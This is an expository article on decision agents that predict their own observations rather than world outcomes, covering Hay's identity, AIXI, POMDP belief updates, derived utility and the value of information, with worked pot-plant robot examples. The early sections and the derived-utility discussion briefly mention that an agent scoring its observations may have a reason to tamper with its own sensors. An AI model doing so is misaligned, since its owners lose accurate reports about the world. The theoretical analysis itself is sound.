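# Decision agents that predict observations rather than outcomes

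## What does a decision agent predict, and why might it predict observations?

A decision agent chooses its actions by comparing the probable results of each. A chess program does this, and so, roughly, does a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The comparison requires probabilities for what follows each action and a score for how good each result would be. Textbook examples usually assign the probabilities to states of the world, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge holds. Theorists of general-purpose artificial agents often assign them to something narrower, the agent's own next input, such as a camera image or a meter reading. Such an agent has to infer anything about the patient or the bridge from the record of its actions and inputs.

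Whether an agent predicts observations or outcomes affects what its designer must supply and how it can learn. It can also affect whether the agent has a reason to interfere with its own sensors, depending on how the agent scores results.

### Actions, observations and outcomes

At each time step, the agent sends out an action (a motor command, a switch setting, a line of text) and receives an observation, which is whatever arrives at its input in that step. The history, written h, is the ordered record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

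*Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) describes an agent as a system that interacts with its environment only through an input/output channel. Everything the agent learns about the world therefore has to come through its observations.

An outcome is the state or course of the world that the designer cares about, whether or not the agent ever observes it. Hay calls this an "effect", and his examples range from a room's temperature over time to the state of the universe for the next T years. If an air conditioner's thermometer is broken, the outcome is still the room's actual temperature, whatever the thermometer reads.

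Authors use different words for an observation. Hay uses "input", de Blanc (2009) uses "perception" in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use "percept" in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter's percept can include a reward, which is a number the agent receives with the rest of its input. The standard agents in this literature try to collect as much reward as possible.

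### An agent that predicts outcomes

The simplest decision agent has a model that goes straight from choices to outcomes. Write P(e | c) for the probability of outcome e given choice c. The vertical bar means "given", and a probability of this form is a conditional probability: in general P(A | B) is the probability that A and B both hold, divided by the probability that B holds. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. The expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

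E[U | c] = sum over e of U(e) P(e | c)

The agent picks the choice with the highest sum. Hay illustrates this with a robot that looks for a pet and can choose between two actions, a1 and a2.

| | Spider | Nothing | Cat | Turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of finding it | −10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability if the robot takes a1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Probability if the robot takes a2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 |

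For a1 the sum is 10 × 0.60 − 10 × 0.40 = 2. For a2 it is 5 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.05 = 3.5. The robot chooses a2 because a1 carries a 40% risk of a spider, even though a turtle is worth twice as much as a cat. Hay concedes that humans don't work like this, and treats expected utility as a common simplification of what people want.

The utilities alone don't settle the choice. If the chance of a turtle under a1 rose above 0.675, with the spider taking the remainder, a1 would come out ahead. So it matters where the probabilities come from and how the agent revises them, and the standard tool for revising them is Bayes' theorem:

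P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

Hay doesn't describe the two actions, so suppose that a1 means reaching behind the sofa, and that the robot's microphone picks up a scraping noise from there before the robot reaches. Suppose also that a turtle would make such a noise half the time and a spider one time in twenty. The overall probability of the noise is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.32. The turtle accounts for 0.30 of that, so its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. The expected utility of a1 rises from 2 to 8.75, and the robot should now choose a1, provided the noise gives no information about the outcome of a2. The noise has reversed the decision even though it is an observation with no utility assigned to it, not an outcome.

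### An agent that predicts only its next observation

Hay's table gives the probabilities, but a robot in an actual house would have to learn them from a stream of pictures and sounds.

The alternative is an observation model, which covers only that stream. It gives P(x | h, a), the probability that the next observation is x, given the history h and the next action a. Multiplying these probabilities across steps gives the probability of a whole sequence of observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives a small example in which the environment produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent sees 1, 0, 1, the model's probability for that sequence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. In a less trivial environment, the probability of each observation would change with the history and the action.

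*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses the same definition for the true environment, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent's model of it, which the agent typically learns from data. The definition's one constraint is that an action has no effect on earlier observations.

Nothing in the observation model refers to turtles. If someone wants the robot to find one, the agent needs a further step, outside that model, to turn a history h into probabilities of outcomes e, written P(e | h).

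### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known observation model in this literature is also the most extreme, because it assumes almost nothing about the world except that it is computable. It builds on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for settings without actions. In that setting, a black box emits symbols, and the predictor gives probabilities for the next one.

The hypotheses are computer programs, and their weights are updated by Bayes' theorem. A program q of length |q| bits starts with weight 2^−|q|, so each extra bit halves the weight. To keep the total weight at or below 1, the programming language must not allow any valid program to be the beginning of a longer valid program. When a symbol arrives, every program that would have produced a different symbol is eliminated. The probability of the next symbol is the share of the remaining weight that belongs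 to programs that output it next.

A toy version has three programs with invented lengths. The first prints 0 forever and is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. The second repeats 01 forever and is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The third prints 0101 and then only 1s, and is 8 bits long, so its weight is 1/256. The box emits 0, 1, 0, 1. The first program, which started with the largest weight, fails at the second symbol. The other two match all four symbols, but the second program prints 0 next and the third prints 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9 and 1 a probability of 1/9.

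AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, adds actions to Solomonoff induction. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents this as a single change, from predicting computable sequences to predicting computable environments. Each program now takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. To calculate P(x | h, a), AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that match the record h and would output x after action a, then divides by the total weight of all programs that match h.

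Each observation includes a reward, and AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this expectation as taken over all future perceptions from all environments consistent with past perceptions.

A surviving program may well simulate a house with a cat in it to produce the right camera pictures, but AIXI's calculation uses only the program's outputs. Hay therefore says that a reward-maximising agent can treat its environment as a black box, a function from the agent's outputs to its inputs.

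In principle, such a model could predict very well. According to *The New AI*, AIXI's probabilities for its next inputs converge to the true ones as the interaction goes on, provided that the true probabilities are computable. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but calls them impractical. It also suggests that training a very large model to predict the next item in internet-scale data can count as a resource-bounded approximation of the same ideal, though it describes its wider case for taking today's methods that far as neither complete nor conclusive. This section uses AIXI only to show that an agent that learns and acts can be completely specified without a list of what the world contains.

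### What the model predicts and what the utility scores

AIXI both predicts and scores observations, since reward is part of its input. But a designer can choose what the model predicts separately from what the utility function scores, so an agent that predicts only its inputs can still care about more than its inputs. Each choice can be either observations or outcomes, which gives four combinations.

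| | Utility scores outcomes | Utility scores observations |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts outcomes | A gardener works out whether watering will save the tomatoes, and cares whether they live. | An amateur astronomer works out where Saturn and the clouds will be tonight, and cares about the view in the eyepiece. |
| Model predicts observations | A parent has learned what the baby monitor plays after a feed and after a missed one, and cares whether the baby is well. | A listener has learned what each radio station plays at this hour, and cares what comes out of the speaker. |

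The gardener corresponds to Hay's pet-finding robot, and the listener to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to maximise functions of the whole interaction history, not just a sum of rewards. This allows far more goals, but the functions still score a record of actions and percepts. De Blanc's agent also has a utility function over sequences of perceptions, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves.

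The parent's position, the one people most often overlook, is Hay's general case, in which the model predicts inputs and the utility function scores effects. Hibbard gives an example of scoring something out of view. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, believes they are resting because he can't hear them, and judges them reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model of the dogs, which he built from past observations, rather than on anything he observes of them now.

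A LessWrong post, *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, separates prediction from scoring in AIXI's formulas. It keeps the sum over programs, with the same weights, but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function of the program itself and the agent's actions.

Predicting observations and predicting outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because they coincide in simple cases. Hay's thermostat has a utility that penalises the squared gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature. He assumes a perfect temperature reading, so scoring the room and scoring the reading always give the same number. The distinction matters only when the reading can be wrong, or when the agent can make it wrong.

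The astronomer's combination has a large literature. Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent models hidden states of the world and predicts how they will change and what it will observe as a result. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent's preferences are over observations. The agent also favours actions that reduce its uncertainty about the hidden states, so its score doesn't depend only on what it observes. These models give probabilities for both states and observations, so the rows of the table are less sharply divided than the columns.

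In active inference, "outcome" usually means observation, which is the reverse of the usage here. Friston and colleagues write that hidden states generate outcomes, and they infer the states from the outcomes. In *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), likewise, one matrix predicts hidden states, another maps the predicted states to "outcomes", and a preference vector C scores those outcomes. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) describes the same C as encoding preferences over observations. So when *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes behaviour directed at "preferred states, rather than preferred outcomes", it is contrasting states of the world with observations. De Blanc isn't working in active inference, but he also says "outcome" for what is formally a sequence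 of perceptions. In these active inference papers, "policy" usually means a sequence of actions, not a rule that responds to histories.

Not all active-inference authors place preferences on observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) allows for desired observations, environmental states, or both. It is safer to check what a paper's preference function takes as its argument than to rely on what the authors call it.

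### Reasons to predict observations

A designer who cares about turtles might still build a model that predicts camera pictures, partly because the interface fixes the set of possible observations. A black-and-white sensor of 100 by 100 pixels can deliver 2^10,000 different pictures. That number is huge, but an engineer knows it before switching the robot on. Hay writes that inputs and outputs have fixed definitions in terms of the interface, "but E can be anything".

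The designer therefore doesn't have to list the possible states of the world in advance. Such a list would be easy to write for some environments, such as chess, which Hibbard puts among those that a designer knows completely and can program into the agent. He classes the physical world as an environment that designers know something about but that is too complex and dynamic to pre-program, and he also allows for environments about which they know nothing. An agent can begin learning an observation model in any of these. The hypotheses can include whatever internal states are useful for prediction, as Solomonoff's programs do, without the designer naming them. This only postpones part of the work, because a designer who wants the turtle found must eventually specify what counts as a turtle.

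Hay argues that choosing P(x | h, a) is simpler than choosing the probabilities of effects, because the agent can test this prediction at every time step and so "learn from error". The model assigns probabilities to the next observation, and the agent can then compare them with what it observes.

Hibbard's tiny environment shows how strong this test can be. His model gives each observation a 0.8 chance of being a 1, while a rival model might treat each as a fair coin toss. The two models assign the record 1, 0, 1 probabilities of 0.128 and 0.125, so it barely favours Hibbard's. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of his model by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1s, the evidence favours Hibbard's model by more than 200 million to one. The agent can work this out from its observations alone, without labels or being told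 which model is right.

Hay's short statement of the argument leaves out its limits. The agent can test its predictions only for the actions it takes, so a robot that never opens the cellar door gets no correction of its predictions about the cellar. A full observation model must also assign probabilities to everything in the camera picture, the wallpaper as well as the turtle, even though most of the picture has no bearing on anything the designer cares about. Someone who already has a good list of outcomes, and records of how plenty of past cases turned out, might reasonably predict outcomes instead of observations.

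Hay's argument is essentially right for an agent that learns on its own in a world that nobody has catalogued for it. The next observation always arrives, and the model has already assigned it a probability, so the agent can check its prediction. Hay claims this advantage only for the observation model. The agent generally can't check its probabilities of effects given a history in this way, because it has no direct access to the effect. The exception he names is reinforcement learning, where the effect is the reward, which the agent receives through its input channel.

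## How are the probabilities of outcomes recovered from predicted observations?

An agent that predicts only its observations can still calculate how probable an outcome is. For each record of observations it might end up with, it multiplies the probability of that record by the probability of the outcome given that record, then adds the results.

Take a robot that waters a pot plant. When the robot pours, the water reaches the soil with probability 0.8. A sensor in the pot then reads "wet" or "dry", and it is right 90% of the time, whether or not the plant got any water. The owner cares about the plant, but the robot observes only the reading. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

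| | Sensor reads "wet" | Sensor reads "dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant watered | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Plant not watered | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 |

The robot's observation model covers only the bottom row. After a wet reading, the probability that the plant got water is 0.72 / 0.74, or 0.973. After a dry reading it is 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.308, which is still nearly one in three because the pour usually works. Weighting these two numbers by the probabilities of the readings gives

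0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

which is the probability that the pour works. The example is circular, since 0.973 and 0.308 come from a table that already contains the 0.80. But an agent that had learned 0.74, 0.973 and 0.308 in some other way would get the same answer, without ever having had a model that goes straight from pouring to watered plants.

### Hay's identity

Hay gives the general formula for an agent that acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, N:

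P(e | policy) = sum over h of P(e | h) P(h | policy)

Here h runs over the complete histories, each N steps long. To derive the formula, start from the fact that the agent will end up with exactly one complete history. The probability of outcome e is therefore the sum, over all complete histories, of the probability that e and that history both occur:

P(e | policy) = sum over h of P(e and h | policy)

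By the definition of conditional probability, each term is a product:

P(e and h | policy) = P(e | h, policy) P(h | policy)

Then the policy drops out of the first factor:

P(e | h, policy) = P(e | h)

Only this last step makes an assumption about the world, which is that the policy provides no information about the outcome beyond what the whole history h provides. Hay's agent acts on the world only through its input/output channel, so h already includes everything by which the policy could affect the plant. The assumption would fail if a neighbour read the robot's program, noticed that it never pours twice, and watered the plant herself. Two robots with different programs could then have identical histories but different chances of a watered plant, and the formula would need P(e | h, policy).

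The history must also be complete. If the owner cares whether the plant is alive in August and the robot is still pouring in July, a record that stops in June leaves out actions that affect the answer.

Hay computes the other factor, P(h | policy), from the observation model. If any action recorded in h differs from the one the policy would have taken, the whole history has probability 0. Otherwise, its probability is the product of P(x | history so far, action) over all steps.

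Adding a second round to the plant example shows how the formula works. The robot's policy is now to pour, read the sensor, pour again if the reading is dry or wait if it is wet, and then take a final reading. Suppose that a watered plant stays watered, that a second pour also works with probability 0.8, and that the sensor's errors are independent. The policy can produce four histories.

| History | P(h given policy) | P(watered given h) | Product |
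|---|---|---|---|
| pour, wet, wait, wet | 0.650 | 0.997 | 0.648 |
| pour, wet, wait, dry | 0.090 | 0.800 | 0.072 |
| pour, dry, pour, wet | 0.205 | 0.982 | 0.202 |
| pour, dry, pour, dry | 0.055 | 0.409 | 0.022 |

The products add up to 0.944, which matches the direct calculation. The first pour works with probability 0.8. With probability 0.18, it fails and the sensor correctly reads dry, and the second pour then works 80% of the time. The total is 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.944. In the remaining cases, either the first pour fails and the sensor wrongly reads wet, or both pours fail.

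### Worlds with hidden states

The formula takes P(e | h) as given. For a world that has a state, Hay shows how to calculate it. Let s be a state history, meaning the full course of the world's states over the N steps. Bayes' theorem gives

P(s | h) = P(observations | s) P(s | actions) / (sum over all state histories s′ of P(observations | s′) P(s′ | actions))

P(s | actions) is the probability that the world follows state history s when given that sequence of actions as input. P(observations | s) is the probability that the agent's sensors would deliver those observations if the world followed s. The denominator makes the results add up to 1. To get the probability of an outcome such as "the plant is watered", the agent adds up P(s | h) over every state history in which the plant is watered.

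The phrase "feeds it" matters in the description of P(s | actions) because the robot's choice of actions can itself be evidence about the plant. In the second round, the robot pours twice only after a dry reading, so anyone who learned that it had poured twice could infer something about the plant. P(s | actions) must exclude that inference, because the dry reading is already among the observations and the robot would otherwise count it twice.

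Hay illustrates the formula with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. His agent observes one region of the board and controls another, while its utility function counts the gliders on the whole board. Most of the gliders may be outside the region the agent observes, but it can still work out which histories of the board fit its record and count the gliders in each.

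The same two ingredients also supply the observation model. The agent predicts its next observation much as AIXI does, but with weighted state histories in place of programs. So a designer with a full model of the hidden states doesn't need to build a separate observation model.

The observations have to follow from the state, with at most some random noise, so the state must include the condition of the sensor. This is easy to leave out because the owner only cares about the plant. Suppose the plant sensor has a 10% error rate because the factory wires one sensor in ten in reverse. Those sensors are always wrong, and the rest are always right. A single wet reading still gives a 0.973 probability that the plant is watered. If the robot waits and gets a second wet reading, the probability stays at 0.973, because a sensor with reversed wiring would repeat its mistake. A robot whose states described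 only the plant, with each reading wrong independently 10% of the time, would raise the probability to 0.997 and underestimate the chance of an unwatered plant by a factor of about nine.

The two models also make different predictions about the readings. With factory faults, a second reading of an undisturbed pot always agrees with the first, whereas with independent errors, a wet reading is followed by another only 88% of the time. So a robot that waits and takes a few extra readings can learn that the errors persist, but repeated readings alone won't show whether the wiring is reversed.

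### Why the inference needs the actions

Suppose the robot pours, the sensor reads dry, and a later reading is wet. If the robot poured again between the readings, the probability that the plant is watered is 0.982. If it only waited, the probability is 0.8, the value it had after the first pour, because one wet reading and one dry reading from the same undisturbed pot cancel out. The observations are the same in both cases, so an inference that used only observations would give the same probability in both.

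The step-by-step form of the calculation shows where the action enters. It comes from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the agent can't see the state of the world, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and each observation gives uncertain evidence about the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing actions in such worlds. The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives its current probability for each hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2010) gives the standard rule for updating it after action a and observation x:

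b′(s′) = O(s′, a, x) × (sum over s of T(s, a, s′) b(s)) / P(x | b, a)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(s′, a, x) is the probability of observing x in the new state after that action. After the first dry reading, the robot assigns a probability of 0.308 to the plant being watered. Pouring again raises this to 0.308 + 0.692 × 0.8 = 0.862 before any new reading arrives, and a wet reading then raises it to 0.982. If the robot waits instead, the probability stays at 0.308, and a wet reading raises it only to 0.8.

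The action appears in T and O because it can change both the world and what the sensor's reading means. For instance, splashing water on the sensor would make a wet reading weaker evidence that the plant got water, even if it did.

A robot that leaves its actions out of the inference will also misjudge what it should do. Suppose the plant starts dry and has no other source of water, so it stays dry if the robot waits. The sensor still reads wet 10% of the time. If the robot applied 0.973 and 0.308 to these wet and dry readings, it would calculate that waiting gives a 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374 chance of a watered plant. If it also had some reason to save water, it might then decide not to pour. Averaging over the robot's past actions doesn't solve this, because the result would depend on how often the robot had poured, but the robot needs to know what will happen if it pours now.

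### The derived utility

The owner doesn't only want probabilities. She wants the robot to choose the policy with the highest expected value of her utility function U. The robot can do this by scoring its own records, provided it uses the right scores. Define the derived utility of a complete history as the expected outcome utility given that history:

u(h) = sum over e of P(e | h) U(e)

If a watered plant is worth 1 and an unwatered one 0, a single pour followed by a wet reading has a derived utility of 0.973, and one followed by a dry reading has 0.308.

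Maximising the expected value of u is the same as maximising the expected value of U. To prove it, start with expected outcome utility and substitute Hay's identity for P(e | policy):

E[U | policy] = sum over e of U(e) P(e | policy)

= sum over e of U(e) × (sum over h of P(e | h) P(h | policy))

= sum over h of P(h | policy) × (sum over e of P(e | h) U(e))

= sum over h of P(h | policy) u(h)

= E[u | policy]

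The third line only changes the order of addition, which is always allowed with finitely many outcomes and histories. The two expectations are equal for every policy, so they rank policies the same way and have the same best policies. For the robot's two-round policy, both are 0.944.

A history utility gives the same score to any two outcomes that leave the same record. When the sensor reads wet after a single pour, the score is 0.973 whether or not the plant got water. The proof shows that this doesn't change the ranking of policies, even for an owner who cares about the plant rather than the reading. The robot can't respond to a difference it never observes, and the score for each record already averages over the watered and unwatered cases, weighted by their probabilities given that record.

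The proof doesn't establish that P(e | h) is accurate. The same outcome inference appears on both sides of the equation, so a robot with a badly mistaken inference would satisfy the equation and still neglect the plant.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls a history utility an observation-utility function, written U. He wants a properly designed U to account for how reliably the agent's sensors report on the real world. The derived utility does this through the outcome inference. The table gives its values after a single pour, for sensors of different quality.

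| How often the sensor is right | P(wet) | u after "wet" | u after "dry" | Expected u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.973 | 0.80 |

If the sensor is right half the time, the reading doesn't affect the score, and if it is usually wrong, a dry reading scores higher than a wet one. The expected score is 0.80 in every row, as it should be, because the plant does equally well in each. A cruder robot that scored every wet reading 1 and every dry reading 0 would have the P(wet) column as its expected score, so it would rate the same pour anywhere from 0.80 to 0.26, depending on the sensor. Hibbard's version of the derived utility splits the calculation into two steps, and is mainly of interest for its effect on the incentive to tamper.

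In POMDPs, designers usually assign a reward at each step instead of scoring a whole course of events at the end. *Generalized Object Search* (2023), on robots that look for objects, starts with a reward that depends on the robot's whole history of experience. It then introduces a hidden state that contains everything relevant to the goal, so the reward can depend on only the state and the action. The robot can't see the state, so it can't calculate that reward exactly. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives the standard substitute, the action's expected reward under the agent's belief about the state, which is the derived utility for a single step.

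The step-by-step version uses what the agent believes at the time, while u(h) uses the complete record. A dry reading on Tuesday can lower the robot's estimate of how well it did on Monday. The two versions still agree in expectation, because changes in beliefs updated by Bayes' theorem average to zero.

### Does every agent maximise some history utility?

The derived utility is one of very many history utilities. A history utility can assign any number to any record, which raises the question of what behaviour the form rules out.

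A longer draft of Dewey's paper argues that any single agent's behaviour can be described as maximising an expected score. Let A be the agent's rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Give a complete history a score of 1 if every action in it is the one A would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 whatever it observes. This is the highest possible score, so the agent maximises the expected score in every environment.

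Suppose a robot pours when its sensor reads wet and waits when it reads dry. The construction gives 1 to "wet, pour" and "dry, wait", and 0 to "wet, wait" and "dry, pour". The robot is perfect by that standard, even though its plants get either too much water or too little.

The score has to depend on actions as well as observations. If the robot's actions made no difference to what it observed, a utility function of the observations alone would rate all policies equally, so it couldn't single out the perverse robot's policy.

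Dewey's draft shows that reward maximisers have a characteristic pattern of behaviour. It includes the argument only to explain why it can't show the same for maximisers of history utilities, which include every possible agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a related result for step-by-step rewards in worlds where the agent can see the state. For any policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. If the policy is deterministic, the paper's construction makes it the only optimal one. If the policy chooses at random, every policy that sticks to the actions it might take is also optimal.

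Critics of Dewey's construction called it trivial. To calculate the score, someone has to run A, see which action it picks, and then label that action with a 1, so the label plays no part in the choice. The utility function also doesn't help anyone predict the agent, because writing it down requires knowing what the agent would do.

Defenders replied that the claim was only about behaviour. A machine that calculated these scores and chose the highest would do whatever the original agent does in the same circumstances, and if A is computable, so are the scores. The reply and the criticism are both correct, because the construction proves that a suitable utility function exists but doesn't explain how the agent chooses or what it is trying to achieve.

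The derived utility avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's choices. The figures 0.973 and 0.308 come from facts about pouring and the sensor, and from what the owner wants. An engineer can write them down before choosing a policy and use them to find the best one. But requiring a history utility to be derived excludes nothing unless someone limits what counts as an outcome, for example to the state of the plant. If outcomes can include the record itself, then setting e equal to h and U equal to u makes every history utility a derived one.

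Circular choices show why that limit matters. Suppose a café customer picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. No utility function of the drinks alone can represent these choices, because the utility of tea would have to be higher than itself. A history utility can represent them by giving 1 to "offered tea or coffee, took tea", 1 to "offered coffee or cocoa, took coffee", and 1 to "offered cocoa or tea, took cocoa". Some dependence on history is sensible, though. Many people want whichever sandwich they didn't have yesterday, and a utility function of sandwiches alone can't represent that preference.

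Suppose, though, that the customer pays a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. After three swaps, they have the original drink again and threepence less. This is a certain loss for someone who cares only about the drink and the money they end up with, but someone whose utility depends on the whole history may have valued the swaps themselves.

Philosophers and economists use examples like this in coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises their conclusion: whatever you care about, you do best by assigning consistent numerical values and maximising their expected sum. Rohin Shah objected that such arguments can't show that an intelligent agent must pursue goals, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts restates the objection with a creature that just twitches around, but argues that coherence arguments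 do imply a push towards goal-directed behaviour.

Shah is right that the argument needs an extra premise, that the agent cares about how things turn out. Such a premise is often easy to find outside the theory. For example, if an employer keeps the traders who end the day with more money, traders who pay for a series of trades that returns them to their original holdings will soon lose their jobs. But the employer's method of selection removes them, since even these traders would have been maximising a history utility all along.

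The construction also means that nobody can infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour without further assumptions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) faces this problem when trying to recover a reward machine, a small automaton that makes rewards depend on what has happened so far. It calls the problem ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same policy optimal. It defines the minimal machine as the one with the fewest nodes among those that lead to the same behaviour. Preferring the smallest machine would rule out Dewey's construction for most complicated agents, because that construction copies the whole of A into the utility function. This preference is still an assumption about the agent, since a larger machine would fit the observed behaviour just as well.

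So any one policy can come out best, but the form restricts how the policies can rank against one another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example of a small environment with four policies. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, or 12 after fixing the order of one pair to remove a symmetry. Reward functions can produce only six of those 12.

The plant robot example shows why a restriction of this kind arises for history utilities too. Suppose the robot takes a reading and then either pours or waits. It has four policies: always pour, always wait, pour only if the reading is dry, and pour only if it is wet. Each policy's expected score is a weighted average of its score after a wet reading and its score after a dry one, with the same weights for all four. "Always pour" and "always wait" together include each combination of reading and action exactly once,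 and so do the other two policies, so the expected scores in each pair add up to the same total.

Now suppose the owner is testing the sensor and wants the robot to ignore it. She doesn't mind whether the robot always pours or always waits. No history utility can rank both of those policies above both of the others, because the two pairs must have equal totals. If she makes the two policies she wants tie for best, all four tie. Whether the robot ignores its sensor depends partly on what it would have done after the other reading, which a single history doesn't record.

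## How does planning change?

The plant robot can choose a policy but not the history that results from it. The number of policies grows too fast with the number of rounds to compare them one at a time. With two actions (pour or wait), two possible readings and two rounds, a policy needs a first action and then a second action for each reading, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. With ten rounds there are about 10^308. An agent with an observation model can find the best policy without listing them all, by working backwards from the end of every possible history.

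### Working backwards from the end

Hay sets this calculation out as an "expectimax tree". Its leaves are the complete histories, and each leaf gets its derived utility, u(h), as a score. From there the agent works back towards the present with two alternating steps:

Q(h, a) = sum over x of P(x | h, a) V(h, a, x)

V(h) = maximum over a of Q(h, a)

V(h) is the expected score after history h if the agent acts as well as it can from then on. For a complete history, V(h) is u(h). Q(h, a) is the expected score if the agent takes action a after h and then acts as well as it can. The agent can choose its actions but not its observations, so it maximises over actions and averages over observations.

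Suppose the plant starts dry and the owner dislikes wasting water, so her outcome utility u(h) is 0.1 lower for every history with two pours. The table covers the half of the tree that begins with a pour. Each product is the probability of a final reading times the score of the history it completes.

| First reading | Second action | Final reading wet | Final reading dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
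| wet | wait | 0.878 × 0.997 | 0.122 × 0.800 | 0.973 |
| wet | pour | 0.896 × 0.899 | 0.104 × 0.853 | 0.895 |
| dry | wait | 0.346 × 0.800 | 0.654 × 0.047 | 0.308 |
| dry | pour | 0.789 × 0.882 | 0.211 × 0.309 | 0.762 |

The robot should wait after a wet reading and pour again after a dry one. The first reading is wet with probability 0.74, so pouring first has an expected score of 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.762 = 0.918. If the robot waits first, its best option is to pour in the second round, for an expected score of 0.80. It should therefore start by pouring.

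This works because the best action after a dry reading doesn't depend on what the robot would have done after a wet one, so the robot can choose an action for each reading separately. It makes all these choices before it first moves, and Hay remarks that such an agent "plans its entire life before its first action".

Working backwards takes much less computation than listing policies, but it still takes a lot. Each round multiplies the number of leaves by the number of actions times the number of possible observations.

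| Rounds | Leaves | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 10^308 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | a number with over 300,000 digits |

These figures are for a sensor with two readings. With a black-and-white camera of 100 by 100 pixels, a single round would have 2 × 2^10,000 leaves. Exact expectimax is therefore practical only for toy problems, and a working planner has to sample from the tree, cut it short or merge some of its branches.

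### What a reading is worth

The robot in the example benefits from the first reading even though it has no curiosity and gets no bonus for gathering information. Without that reading, it would have to decide in advance whether to pour a second time. Pouring once would score 0.80, and pouring twice would score 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86. With the reading, it scores 0.918, an improvement of 0.058 over pouring twice, so it should take the reading if doing so deducts less than 0.058 from its score. The final reading adds nothing to the score because no action follows it.

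The value of a sensor reading depends on the decision as well as on the sensor. The robot should pour twice regardless of the reading if the penalty for a second pour is below about 0.02, and should never pour twice if it is above about 0.55. In both cases the reading has no value, even though the sensor is just as accurate. The reading is most valuable, at about 0.10, when the penalty is 0.16, where the two plans would be equally good for a robot without a sensor.

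Kaelbling and colleagues consider robots that can ask for directions, read a map or look for a landmark. Their framework treats these actions like any others. The observation probabilities describe how informative each action is, and the planner chooses to look when the expected improvement in its later choices exceeds the penalty for looking.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general result of this kind in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises it as a proof that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. He notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The proof rests on one inequality:

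sum over x of P(x) × (maximum over a of E[U | a, x]) ≥ maximum over a of (sum over x of P(x) E[U | a, x])

The agent looks before acting on the left side, so it can choose a different action for each result x, while on the right side it must choose one action for all results. An agent that looks can still choose the same action every time, so looking can't lower its expected utility. Looking raises it if there is some chance of a result that would make a different action strictly better than the one it would choose without looking. In the plant example, the left side is 0.918 and the right side is 0.86.

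The theorem requires more than free information. The agent has to update its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and maximise expected utility, both before and after looking. Looking must not use up time, money or anything else the agent values. It must also not change anything that determines whether the available actions succeed, only the agent's beliefs about it. If the robot had to push a probe through the roots to get its reading, it could harm the plant and break this condition. The probabilities P(x) must also be the same whichever action the agent takes afterwards.

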